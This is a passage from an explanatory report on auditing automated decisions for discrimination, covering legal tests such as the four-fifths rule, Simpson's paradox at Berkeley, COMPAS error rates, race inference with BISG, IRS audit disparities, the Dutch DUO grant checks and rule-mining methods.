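Courts have put more weight on statistical significance, which would flag the large batch. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court remarked that a social scientist would doubt a draw was random if the result lay more than two or three standard deviations from the expected number. Most federal courts have since settled on a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations in disparate impact cases.

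The two standards gave opposite results in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeal. The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white ones. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, and the trial judge relied on the four-fifths rule in finding for the department. But the appeals court held that the gap, 7.14 standard deviations by the department's own calculations, was enough for a prima facie case.

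Kayatta used a hypothetical police force of 500 Black and 1,200 white officers to show how erratic the four-fifths rule can be. If the force fires 90 Black officers and no white ones, it passes, because 82% of Black officers keep their jobs compared with 100% of white officers. If it gives raises to 12 white officers and three Black ones, it fails, because the rates are 1% for white officers and 0.6% for Black officers. Treating firing as the "selection" doesn't solve the problem, because firing one Black officer and no white ones would then breach the rule.

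The department also argued that a gap should have to be practically significant, meaning large enough to matter. The court saw some sense in this but knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance. It preferred to let the later steps of the case screen out trivial claims, since a plaintiff who sues over a tiny gap will struggle to prove that another test would make it smaller. Other courts have considered the size of the gap. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York found no disparate impact where the gap was statistically significant but limited in size.

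Automated systems make this disagreement much more important. If a model evaluates a million people in each of two groups and selects around half of them, a gap of 0.14 percentage points is enough to reach 1.96 standard deviations. Almost any system at this scale will show a statistically significant gap between some pair of groups. The First Circuit's approach then moves nearly the whole dispute to justification, where the employer has to produce its evidence. That is reasonable if courts take justification seriously. If they adopt the Justice Department's view of business necessity, employers will have difficulty only at the first step, where the gap is measured.

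The z-test also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. Boston had tested many of the same people year after year, so the department objected to combining the years. The court did not resolve the objection because the department had barely developed it. A lender that rescores the same customers every month would have a much stronger objection.

European judges apply no fixed threshold and have often looked at who makes up the disadvantaged group. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite cases in which the European Court of Justice accepted evidence of sex discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people a rule affected. One of the court's advisers thought that 60% would probably be too low. Under this test, which Wachter and her colleagues call negative dominance, the protected group must be a majority of those who lose and a minority of those who gain.

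Requiring a group to be a majority of the losers works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In the authors' example, a firm with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision against all 10 Black employees. If it also decides against 10 white employees, Black employees are no longer a majority of the losers and the firm passes, although it decided against every Black employee but only 10% of white employees. The authors reasonably want courts to drop this requirement and ask only whether a group makes up a larger share of the losers than of the winners.

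### Whom to count, and at what stage

The pool is the set of people whose outcomes are compared. Suppose an employer hires 40 men and 14 women in a town where men and women each make up half the workforce.

| Pool | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 of 200 hired | 14 of 100 hired | Ratio 0.70 |
| Applicants with the required diploma | 40 of 100 hired | 14 of 40 hired | Ratio 0.88 |
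| Local workforce | 50% of workers | 50% of workers | Women get 26% of the jobs |

If the diploma is necessary, the second row is the fairest comparison. But if the claimant is challenging the diploma requirement, as in *Griggs*, the second row leaves out the people the requirement excluded. The third row can show that an employer's reputation or advertising puts women off applying, but using it can also mean blaming the employer for differences in training or interest that began elsewhere.

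Geography raises the same problem. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of a fire service that recruits across New York City to staff stations in Brooklyn. Either the city or the borough might be the right area for comparison. American courts decide such questions on the facts of each case, while the European Court of Justice considers where the contested rule applies. It rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany, whereas a German court accepted Bavarian figures for a law about Bavarian civil servants. By that logic, a claimant who challenges one bank's threshold should count that bank's applicants, and one who challenges the vendor's model could argue for counting everyone the model scores.

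The choice of groups also matters, because comparing outcomes by race and by sex separately can hide a gap between groups defined by both. Suppose a program passes 20 of 50 white men, 30 of 50 white women, 30 of 50 Black men and 20 of 50 Black women. Men and women pass at the same rate, and so do Black and white applicants, but Black women pass at two thirds the rate of white women.

The ratio also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Suppose a program scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women and shortlists 300 men and 200 women, and interviewers then hire 60 of each. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67 at the shortlist and 1.0 at the end. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates had passed a written test at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of them than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did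 not excuse the state's use of the test, because the success of other Black candidates did not make up for the harm to those the test had wrongly eliminated. At St George's, Clearing had similarly masked the screening program's effect.

Auditors need different measures for raw scores because nobody has yet passed or failed. They can compare average scores, or compute the chance that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman, counting ties as half. Žliobaitė lists the second measure as area under the curve. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Auditors still need to compare selection rates at the threshold the deployer uses, since the same scores can produce a wide gap at one threshold and hardly any at another.

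### Simpson's paradox at Berkeley

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But when statisticians looked for the departments responsible, they found hardly any with a significant bias against women.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments. The next few paragraphs explain the measure in the last column, which is calculated from the same figures.

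| Department | Male applicants | Men admitted | Female applicants | Women admitted | Demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −0.09 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −0.01 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | +0.03 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −0.02 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | +0.04 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −0.05 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | +0.14 |

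Women had a higher admission rate than men in four departments and a slightly lower one in two, but a far lower rate overall. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Most women applied to departments that admitted few applicants of either sex. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined figures vanishes or reverses within the groups that make them up.

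One remedy is to calculate admission rates as if men and women had applied to the same mix of departments. Weighting each department's rates for men and women by its total number of applicants gives overall rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, which turns the apparent bias against women into a small one in their favour.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Demographic disparity compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. At Berkeley, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones in the six departments, so the disparity was 0.14. A positive figure means that the group is worse off. Conditional demographic disparity is the same calculation within each stratum, meaning a set of people who share some relevant feature such as department, followed by an average. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, part of the manual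 for Amazon's machine-learning service, gives the formulas:

*DDᵢ = share of rejections in stratum i − share of acceptances in stratum i*

*CDD = Σ (nᵢ / n) × DDᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of people in stratum *i* and *n* is the total. In department A, women were 19 of the 332 rejected applicants, or 6%, and 89 of the 601 admitted, or 15%. The department's disparity is therefore −0.09, and its weight is 933/4,526. The weighted average over all six departments is −0.02.

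Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell intend this figure to measure the size of the difference, not to serve as a pass-or-fail test. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers under fairness constraints to test whether a developer can reduce bias while leaving room for a judge's interpretation. They describe their results as preliminary.

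Conditional demographic disparity can be small for a small group even when that group fares badly, a weakness its supporters should take more seriously. If half of 9,900 majority applicants succeed and a quarter of 100 minority applicants do, the minority's selection rate is half the majority's. Yet the minority makes up 1.5% of the rejections and 0.5% of the acceptances, a disparity of just 0.01. Anyone reporting the measure for a minority should report the selection rates too.

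Averaging can also hide disparities in individual departments. At Berkeley, departments C and E both had positive disparities, but negative ones elsewhere outweighed them, so the university's average is of little use to a woman who suspects department E of discrimination. But testing every department, and every other way of dividing the applicants, creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no discrimination anywhere, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would test a stratum by itself only if there was a reason to suspect it before anyone looked at the figures.

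### When conditioning hides discrimination

Deciding whether to condition on a feature is harder than deciding how to average. Suppose an employer's software assigns new staff to a senior or junior track, and managers later award bonuses.

| Track | Men with a bonus | Women with a bonus | Rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Junior | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10% |
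| Both | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 42% and 18% |

Overall, women get bonuses at 43% of the men's rate. Within each track the rates are equal, so the conditional demographic disparity is zero. Zero might be a fair description if staff chose their track freely. But if the software put women in the junior track because of their sex, conditioning on track would hide the discrimination.

The arithmetic is the same in both situations, so the justification for conditioning on a feature has to come from outside the data. A feature is a poor choice if the deployer's own decisions produced the group difference in it, or if it mainly stands in for the protected characteristic. Department was a fairly good choice at Berkeley because applicants picked their own. But conditioning on department takes for granted how the university divided places among departments, and someone who thought it had given too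 few places to the subjects women preferred would object.

Leaving out a relevant feature can mislead just as badly, as it did in the first Berkeley figures. The most informative report gives the overall gap, the gap after conditioning, and a reason for conditioning on each feature. If the two gaps differ greatly, the parties at least know which feature they are arguing about.

### COMPAS and the conflict between error measures

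The measures so far don't depend on whether the decisions were right. If the deployer later learns what happened to each person, it can also compare mistakes between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. They matched the scores with court records, counted a new offense within two years as reoffending, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their analysis of errors covered 7,214 people, including these defendants:

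| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

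The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who got a higher-risk score, and it was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who got a low score, was higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both races, which the last row roughly supports. Statisticians call the share in that row the positive predictive value. Calibration, a stricter version of the same idea, requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group.

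Both sides were describing the same table, and no adjustment to the program could have fully satisfied both. Suppose 500 people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, and 200 in another group of 1,000. Suppose also that a program catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

- In the first group it catches 300 reoffenders. They are 60% of the people it flags, so it flags 500 in all, including 200 who won't reoffend. The false positive rate is 200 of 500, or 40%.
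- In the second group it catches 120 reoffenders and flags 200 people, including 80 who won't reoffend. The false positive rate is 80 of 800, or 10%.

To bring the second group's false positive rate up to 40%, the program would have to flag 320 people wrongly. Then only 27% of the people it flagged would reoffend, and a flag would mean much less in that group than in the first. In general,

*false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t*

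where *b* is the base rate, *v* the positive predictive value and *t* the share of reoffenders the program catches. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program makes no false accusations at all or catches nobody.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from the difference in base rates. Black defendants' false positive rate was 1.91 times that of white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. The program also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.38, while its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants reduces the gap by a factor of 0.85. The base rates therefore explain much, but not all, of the disparity, and a different threshold would have changed the rest.

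The base rates are open to dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in ProPublica's two-year data, which kept too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rates and predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, since each of those is calculated only among people with the same outcome. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests and charges rather than offences, and police may not catch offenders of every race equally often. Žliobaitė warns that error measures can miss that kind of bias entirely.

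ProPublica also found that the scores were clearly miscalibrated by sex. Of the women with a high-risk score, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it. A separate scale would make the scores more accurate, but it would give a man and a woman with identical answers different results. Using such a scale in hiring or lending in Britain could be direct discrimination.

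### Which measures have a legal test behind them

An employment lawyer with the COMPAS table would start with the selection rates and ignore the error rates. About 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants got a low score, a ratio of 0.63 and a gap of more than 18 standard deviations. Title VII does not govern bail decisions, but similar figures from a hiring test would be enough for the statistical part of a prima facie case, regardless of which side was right in the dispute over bias.

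Errors become relevant after a difference in outcomes has been shown. The Boston officers believed that the hair test produced false positives for Black people, and the department wanted to leave out of the comparison anyone it said the test had correctly identified. The court refused, because accuracy was at most relevant to whether the test was justified. Unequal error rates can therefore help a plaintiff attack a business necessity defence, or help a British claimant argue that a rule is disproportionate, but neither legal system requires them to be equal.

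| Measure | Legal role |
|---|---|
| Selection rates and their difference | Basic evidence of disparate impact or particular disadvantage |
| Adverse impact ratio below 0.8 | Rule of thumb for US employment agencies, not binding on courts |
| z of about 2 or more | Usual convention in US courts; no fixed role in the EU or UK |
| Odds ratio | No test of its own; appears in experts' regressions |
| Protected group's share of those disadvantaged | Used by the European Court of Justice, mainly in sex cases |
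| Conditional demographic disparity | Academic proposal that resembles the comparisons European courts make |
| Error rates and calibration | No test; evidence about justification |

Computer scientists often overstate the legal status of the 0.8 ratio. Žliobaitė wrote that US courts deem decisions discriminatory when the ratio is below 80%, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test. *Jones* contradicts both claims. Watkins and colleagues trace the confusion to researchers who named the ratio "disparate impact" and built it into software toolkits under that name. They go slightly too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a court's finding, since Kayatta accepted that it can be a helpful benchmark.

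They also found that the researchers had changed the formula. The federal rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, whereas the researchers' version compares a minority with the majority. If an employer selects 50% of its majority applicants, 60% of a second group and 45% of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.90 in the researchers' version and 0.75 under the federal rule. A toolkit that uses the majority as its reference would pass this employer, but the agencies' rule of thumb would flag it.

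## Testing for discrimination when group membership is not recorded

Some deployers have no group labels because the law limits what they can ask. American lenders have to record race on mortgage applications, but federal rules stop them from asking about it on applications for most other consumer loans. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It does not cover sex or age, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) notes, so these are easier to study in Europe. Other deployers could ask, but would rather not hold data that a court might suspect them of using.

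### Asking people and linking records

The most direct remedy is to ask people which groups they belong to and keep the answers from whoever makes the decisions. In most settings, asking is also the only practical way to learn about religion or disability. But it cannot fill in missing records for past decisions, and the people who don't answer may differ from those who do. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and surveys everyone afterwards. If all the successful applicants answer but only half of the rejected ones do, the selection rate appears to be 57% (40 of 70) instead of 40%.

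A deployer can also send its records to an organisation that holds the missing information, such as a national statistics office. The office matches them with its own records and returns only totals, so the deployer never learns any individual's origin. Statistics Netherlands, for example, rounds such counts to the nearest ten and does not publish results for groups of fewer than ten people. These rules protect privacy but make small groups hard to study. Matching also works only for characteristics that the office records.

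### Inferring race from names and addresses

When they can neither ask nor link, American analysts usually estimate race from surnames and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the two clues using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes its ingredients, which fit together like this:

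*P(r | s, g) = [P(r | s) × P(g | r)] / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]*

Here *P(r | s)* is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*, and *P(g | r)* is the share of that group's national population who live in area *g*. Both come from census tables. The denominator sums over every group so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to three of every 100,000 Black Americans and one of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each share by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67%. A later version of the method also uses first names. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among white people, the two products become equal and the probability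 falls to 50%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which covers LinkedIn's use of BISG, gives a real example in which someone called Diaz in the ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but Asian Americans called Nguyen and Asian Americans called Patel, for instance, tend to live in different places. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that such patterns bias the estimates for minorities. Census data add further errors, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

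### How thresholding distorts the gap

The auditor must still estimate the disparity from these probabilities. A common shortcut is thresholding, which assigns each person to a single group. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives the example of a person with a 61% probability of being Black who is recorded as Black.

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants. Half of them have a 61% probability of being Black, half have a 10% probability, and these probabilities are accurate. The lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of everyone else, a gap of 20 percentage points. It therefore refuses 222 people in the first half and 120 in the second. An auditor who sees only the probabilities and the refusals could estimate the gap in three ways.

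| Method | Calculation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | 22.2% − 12.0% | 10.2 points |
| Weighting: count each person in the first half as 61% Black and 39% not, and so on | 20.8% − 15.1% | 5.7 points |
| Regression: divide the difference in refusal rates by the difference in probabilities | 10.2 / (0.61 − 0.10) | 20 points |

Thresholding misses about half the gap because 39% of the people it labels Black are not Black. Weighting is even less accurate, while regression estimates the gap correctly.

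Suppose instead that the lender ignores race but penalises certain postcodes, so that it refuses 22.2% of everyone in the first half and 12% of everyone in the second. The auditor sees the same data as before, but the true gap is now 5.7 points. Weighting gives the correct gap, while thresholding nearly doubles it and regression more than triples it. The auditor needs some people whose race is known to tell the two situations apart.

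A more accurate classifier may not fix this. *STRATA* (2025) warns that fixed labels can shrink measured gaps even when most of the labels are correct. It also cites Greenwald and colleagues, who found that errors in inferred race distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from first names, surnames and addresses. Their data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated the racial disparity in audit rates by weighting and by regression, and used the two results as the ends of a range.

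The true gap lies inside that range if two conditions hold. First, Black taxpayers must face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, which makes the weighting estimate too low. Second, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability must face more audits, which makes the regression estimate too high. The researchers found that both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they had matched to North Carolina voter records, where people state their own race.

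The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression put the gap at 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Estimates from addresses alone gave similar results, as did returns from four other years between 2010 and 2018. Even the lower end of the range is a large disparity, so the range is much better evidence than a single estimate would be.

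Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Among people who did not claim it, the estimated gap was 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points, though the higher figure may not be an upper limit.

Black claimants were audited more often at every level of underreporting, so differences in how much tax people underreported did not explain the gap. The researchers then used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Selection aimed at wrongly claimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others, while selection aimed at all unpaid tax picked them less often. The claimants who owed most tended to have undeclared business income and were disproportionately not Black, whereas Black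 claimants' returns more often seemed to break the rules on claiming children. The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, so the simulations show how much the choice of target can matter but not exactly how the model produced the gap.

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of people claiming such credits, and said it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax inspectorate, reports that the division handling most of these audits cut them by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model, developed two pilot models, and planned to check the results by inferring race from names and addresses.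 But it had set no target for reducing the disparity. That is a serious omission, because halving the number of audits halves the gap in percentage points even if Black claimants remain three or four times as likely to be audited.

According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the IRS also counted an audit as having found an error when the taxpayer simply failed to answer its letters. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The IRS used past results to help plan later audits, so it risked selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax.

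### The Dutch student-grant checks

From 2012 to 2023, staff at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on three factors, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those living closer to their parents. The scores were used to sort students into risk categories.

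The profile contained nothing about ethnicity, and its effect on students with a migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years. By then it had scored over 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues used the case to test a tool that looks for disadvantaged groups without group labels. It starts with all the students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster whose members differ most on a chosen measure, in this case whether the profile rated them high risk. It stops when another split would make the clusters too small. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias, the researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data, checked the differences on the other 20%, and corrected for running several tests. The tool found three clusters among 214,599 students from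 2014.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from Statistics Netherlands, which counted the students who were born outside Europe, or had a parent who was, for each combination of education, age and distance. The researchers never saw any individual student's background. If background made no difference to a student's chance of a high-risk rating within each cluster, the table implies that the profile rated about 28% of students with a non-European background high risk, compared with 18% of the rest. This estimate uses the same weighting method, with clusters in place of names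 and addresses, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

The tool contributed less to the audit than the official statistics did. It sorted students by the same three features that determined their scores, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different scores, and anyone who read the profile could have predicted which students would score highest. Every risk profile rates some people higher than others, but this one was suspect because of its link with migration background, which the tool could not detect. The tool would be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where it could help an auditor decide which groups to investigate first. Holstege and colleagues agree that it cannot establish discrimination without human experts.

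### European law on sensitive data

The GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data apply even when a European auditor infers ethnicity from names. The European Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers sensitive information that someone could deduce from other data. The auditor therefore needs a legal exception, and the EU's AI Act contains one for detecting bias. That exception originally applied to the providers (developers) of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring.

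The EU widened the exception in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says took effect on 27 July. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for high-risk providers:

- Using the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
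- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider must limit re-use of the data and apply state-of-the-art security.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

National Law Review reports that in January the data protection authorities recommended that the processing remain strictly necessary and that its scope be clearly defined.

Article 4a removes a legal excuse for not testing, but it helps claimants much less. It gives outside researchers no permission of their own, and the deletion it requires could destroy the labels needed later to prove what the system did before it was corrected. Auditors should at least keep the group totals. Britain has had a broader exception since 2018, which lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment.

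### The proposal to end American employers' reports

The United States is moving towards collecting less demographic data from employers. Since 1966 the EEOC has required larger employers to file an annual form, the EEO-1, that counts their staff by sex, race and job category. It applies to companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the data typically cover 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the form, five similar reports and the related record-keeping duties. Comments closed on 24 August, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December. Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) advises that employers' existing duties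 remain until there is one.

In its proposal, the EEOC (2026) argues that making employers classify staff by race may be unconstitutional and may encourage them to discriminate to improve their figures. It adds that it can still request records when it investigates a particular complaint. In a press release, the EEOC (2026) puts the cost to employers at almost $275 million a year. Former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel reply that there is little evidence of companies using the data to set quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, cited an investigation of a California supermarket chain that allegedly failed to recruit, hire or promote non-Hispanic people. The chain's EEO-1 data showed a nearly 100% Hispanic workforce.

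Her example shows the weakness of relying on complaints, since people rejected by a screening program rarely know enough to make one. But the EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so it cannot be used to calculate a hiring program's selection rates. The applicant records that employers are supposed to keep under the Uniform Guidelines are more useful for this, but the EEOC plans to repeal those guidelines too. Some local reporting would survive, because California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City require similar reports from large employers, according to CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Scrap EEO-1 Reporting*.

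### Whether to collect the data

There are good reasons to be wary of collecting sensitive data. It can leak, and the organisation that holds it can misuse it. The categories are crude, and inferring people's race means assigning it without asking them. A company that measures its own disparities may create evidence for people who sue it, which gives it a reason not to measure them.

Leaving a question about group membership off a form does not prevent discrimination. At both St George's and DUO, the missing data mainly made the harm harder to see. Inferred group membership can substitute for the missing data when a disparity is as large as the one in tax audits, but it would be of little use if the plausible range ran from a trivial difference to a serious one.

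Separating the labels from the decisions is the better answer to the privacy objection. The Dutch arrangement does this well, because the statistics office holds the data on origin and gives the deployer only totals. Private companies rarely have such a partner, so most will have to ask people directly and keep the answers where neither their recruiters nor their models can use them.

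## Searching decision records for discriminatory patterns

Discrimination discovery is the search of records of past decisions for patterns that suggest unlawful discrimination. Someone who already suspects that a program disadvantages women knows which figures to compare, but an investigator with a bank's file of past decisions may not know whom the bank harmed or in which part of its business.

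The traditional tool is regression, with the protected characteristic as one of the factors. *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013) describes a well-known example, Wennerås and Wold's 1997 study of fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council had funded 16 of 62 men and 4 of 52 women. The regression suggested that a woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score. But analysts usually use regression to test an existing suspicion across all the records. As Romei and colleagues point out, one branch of a bank could turn away a local minority without visibly changing the figures for the entire bank.

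### Mining rules from past decisions

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, proposed a method that automatically searches decision records for pockets of discrimination. It uses association rules, which are statements of the form "records with these entries tend to have that entry too".

1. The investigator lists the protected traits to look for, alone or combined, such as "woman over 50". Other entries, such as "self-employed" and "car loan", can describe a context in which discrimination might occur.
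2. The computer finds every combination of entries that appears in some minimum share of the records. This share is called the support. With a minimum of 1%, the computer ignores patterns that fit fewer than ten people.
3. For each combination, it calculates the rule's confidence, which here is the share of matching applicants whom the bank refused. The bank refused 12 of 16 self-employed women over 50 who wanted a car loan, so the confidence is 75%.
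4. It removes the protected traits and calculates the confidence again. The bank refused 20 of all 80 self-employed applicants for car loans, or 25%.
5. It divides the first confidence by the second. The result, 3, is the extended lift. If this reaches a threshold that the investigator has chosen, the computer flags the rule.

With *A* for the protected traits, *B* for the context and *C* for refusal, the formula is:

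*extended lift = confidence(A, B → C) / confidence(B → C)*

The extended lift makes gaps look smaller than they are, because the context includes the protected group itself. In the example, the bank refused 8 of the other 64 applicants, or 12.5%, so it refused the older women at six times the rate of everyone else. The lift understates the gap most when the protected group is large. If women make up 90% of a context and a bank refuses 60% of the women and 20% of the men, the lift for women is only 1.07. An investigator should therefore compare the two groups' refusal rates before dismissing a rule.

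Here too, the result depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, applied the method to the German credit dataset, a public file that rates 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks. Among people who had no checking account and wanted a used car, 96.3% had a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the women in that group who were not single. The lift for a good rating is 0.88, which looks harmless, but the lift for a bad rating is 4.15. The paper's stricter version of the test calculates both and uses the larger.

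A flagged rule can point to the group and the setting for a disparate impact or indirect discrimination claim. An American plaintiff must also identify the practice that caused the gap, which the rule does not do. The rule also does not account for qualifications unless they are part of the context. For example, the self-employed older women might have had larger debts than the other applicants. Romei and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation, because it results in far too many flagged rules with innocent explanations.

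With a minimum support of 1%, the 1,000 records in the German data produced 1.45 million candidate rules that mention a protected trait. Lowering the minimum to 0.3%, or three people, raised the number to 20 million. The computer extracted and checked all of them in under 12 minutes, but no lawyer could review more than a tiny fraction. Nobody knows which of these customers suffered discrimination, if any did, so researchers cannot use the dataset to measure how often a flagged rule reflects actual discrimination.

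### Finding a proxy with outside data

The method can also expose redlining in a file that does not record race. Ruggieri and colleagues use the example of a lender that gives a bad rating to 95% of applicants from one New York neighbourhood, compared with 25% across the city. Census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are Black.

Suppose the neighbourhood has 1,000 applicants with the same racial make-up as its residents. The lender rates 950 of them bad and 50 good, and 800 of them are Black. Even if all 50 good ratings went to Black applicants, the other 750 Black applicants got bad ones. Their rate of bad ratings is therefore at least 93.75%, or 3.75 times the city average. In general,

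*lowest possible rate for the group = 1 − (1 − γ) / β*

where *γ* is the neighbourhood's rate of bad ratings and *β* is the group's share of its applicants. The bound is useful only when at least one of these figures is very high. If the lender gave bad ratings to 60% of the neighbourhood and half its applicants were Black, the lowest possible rate would be 20%, which is below the city average.

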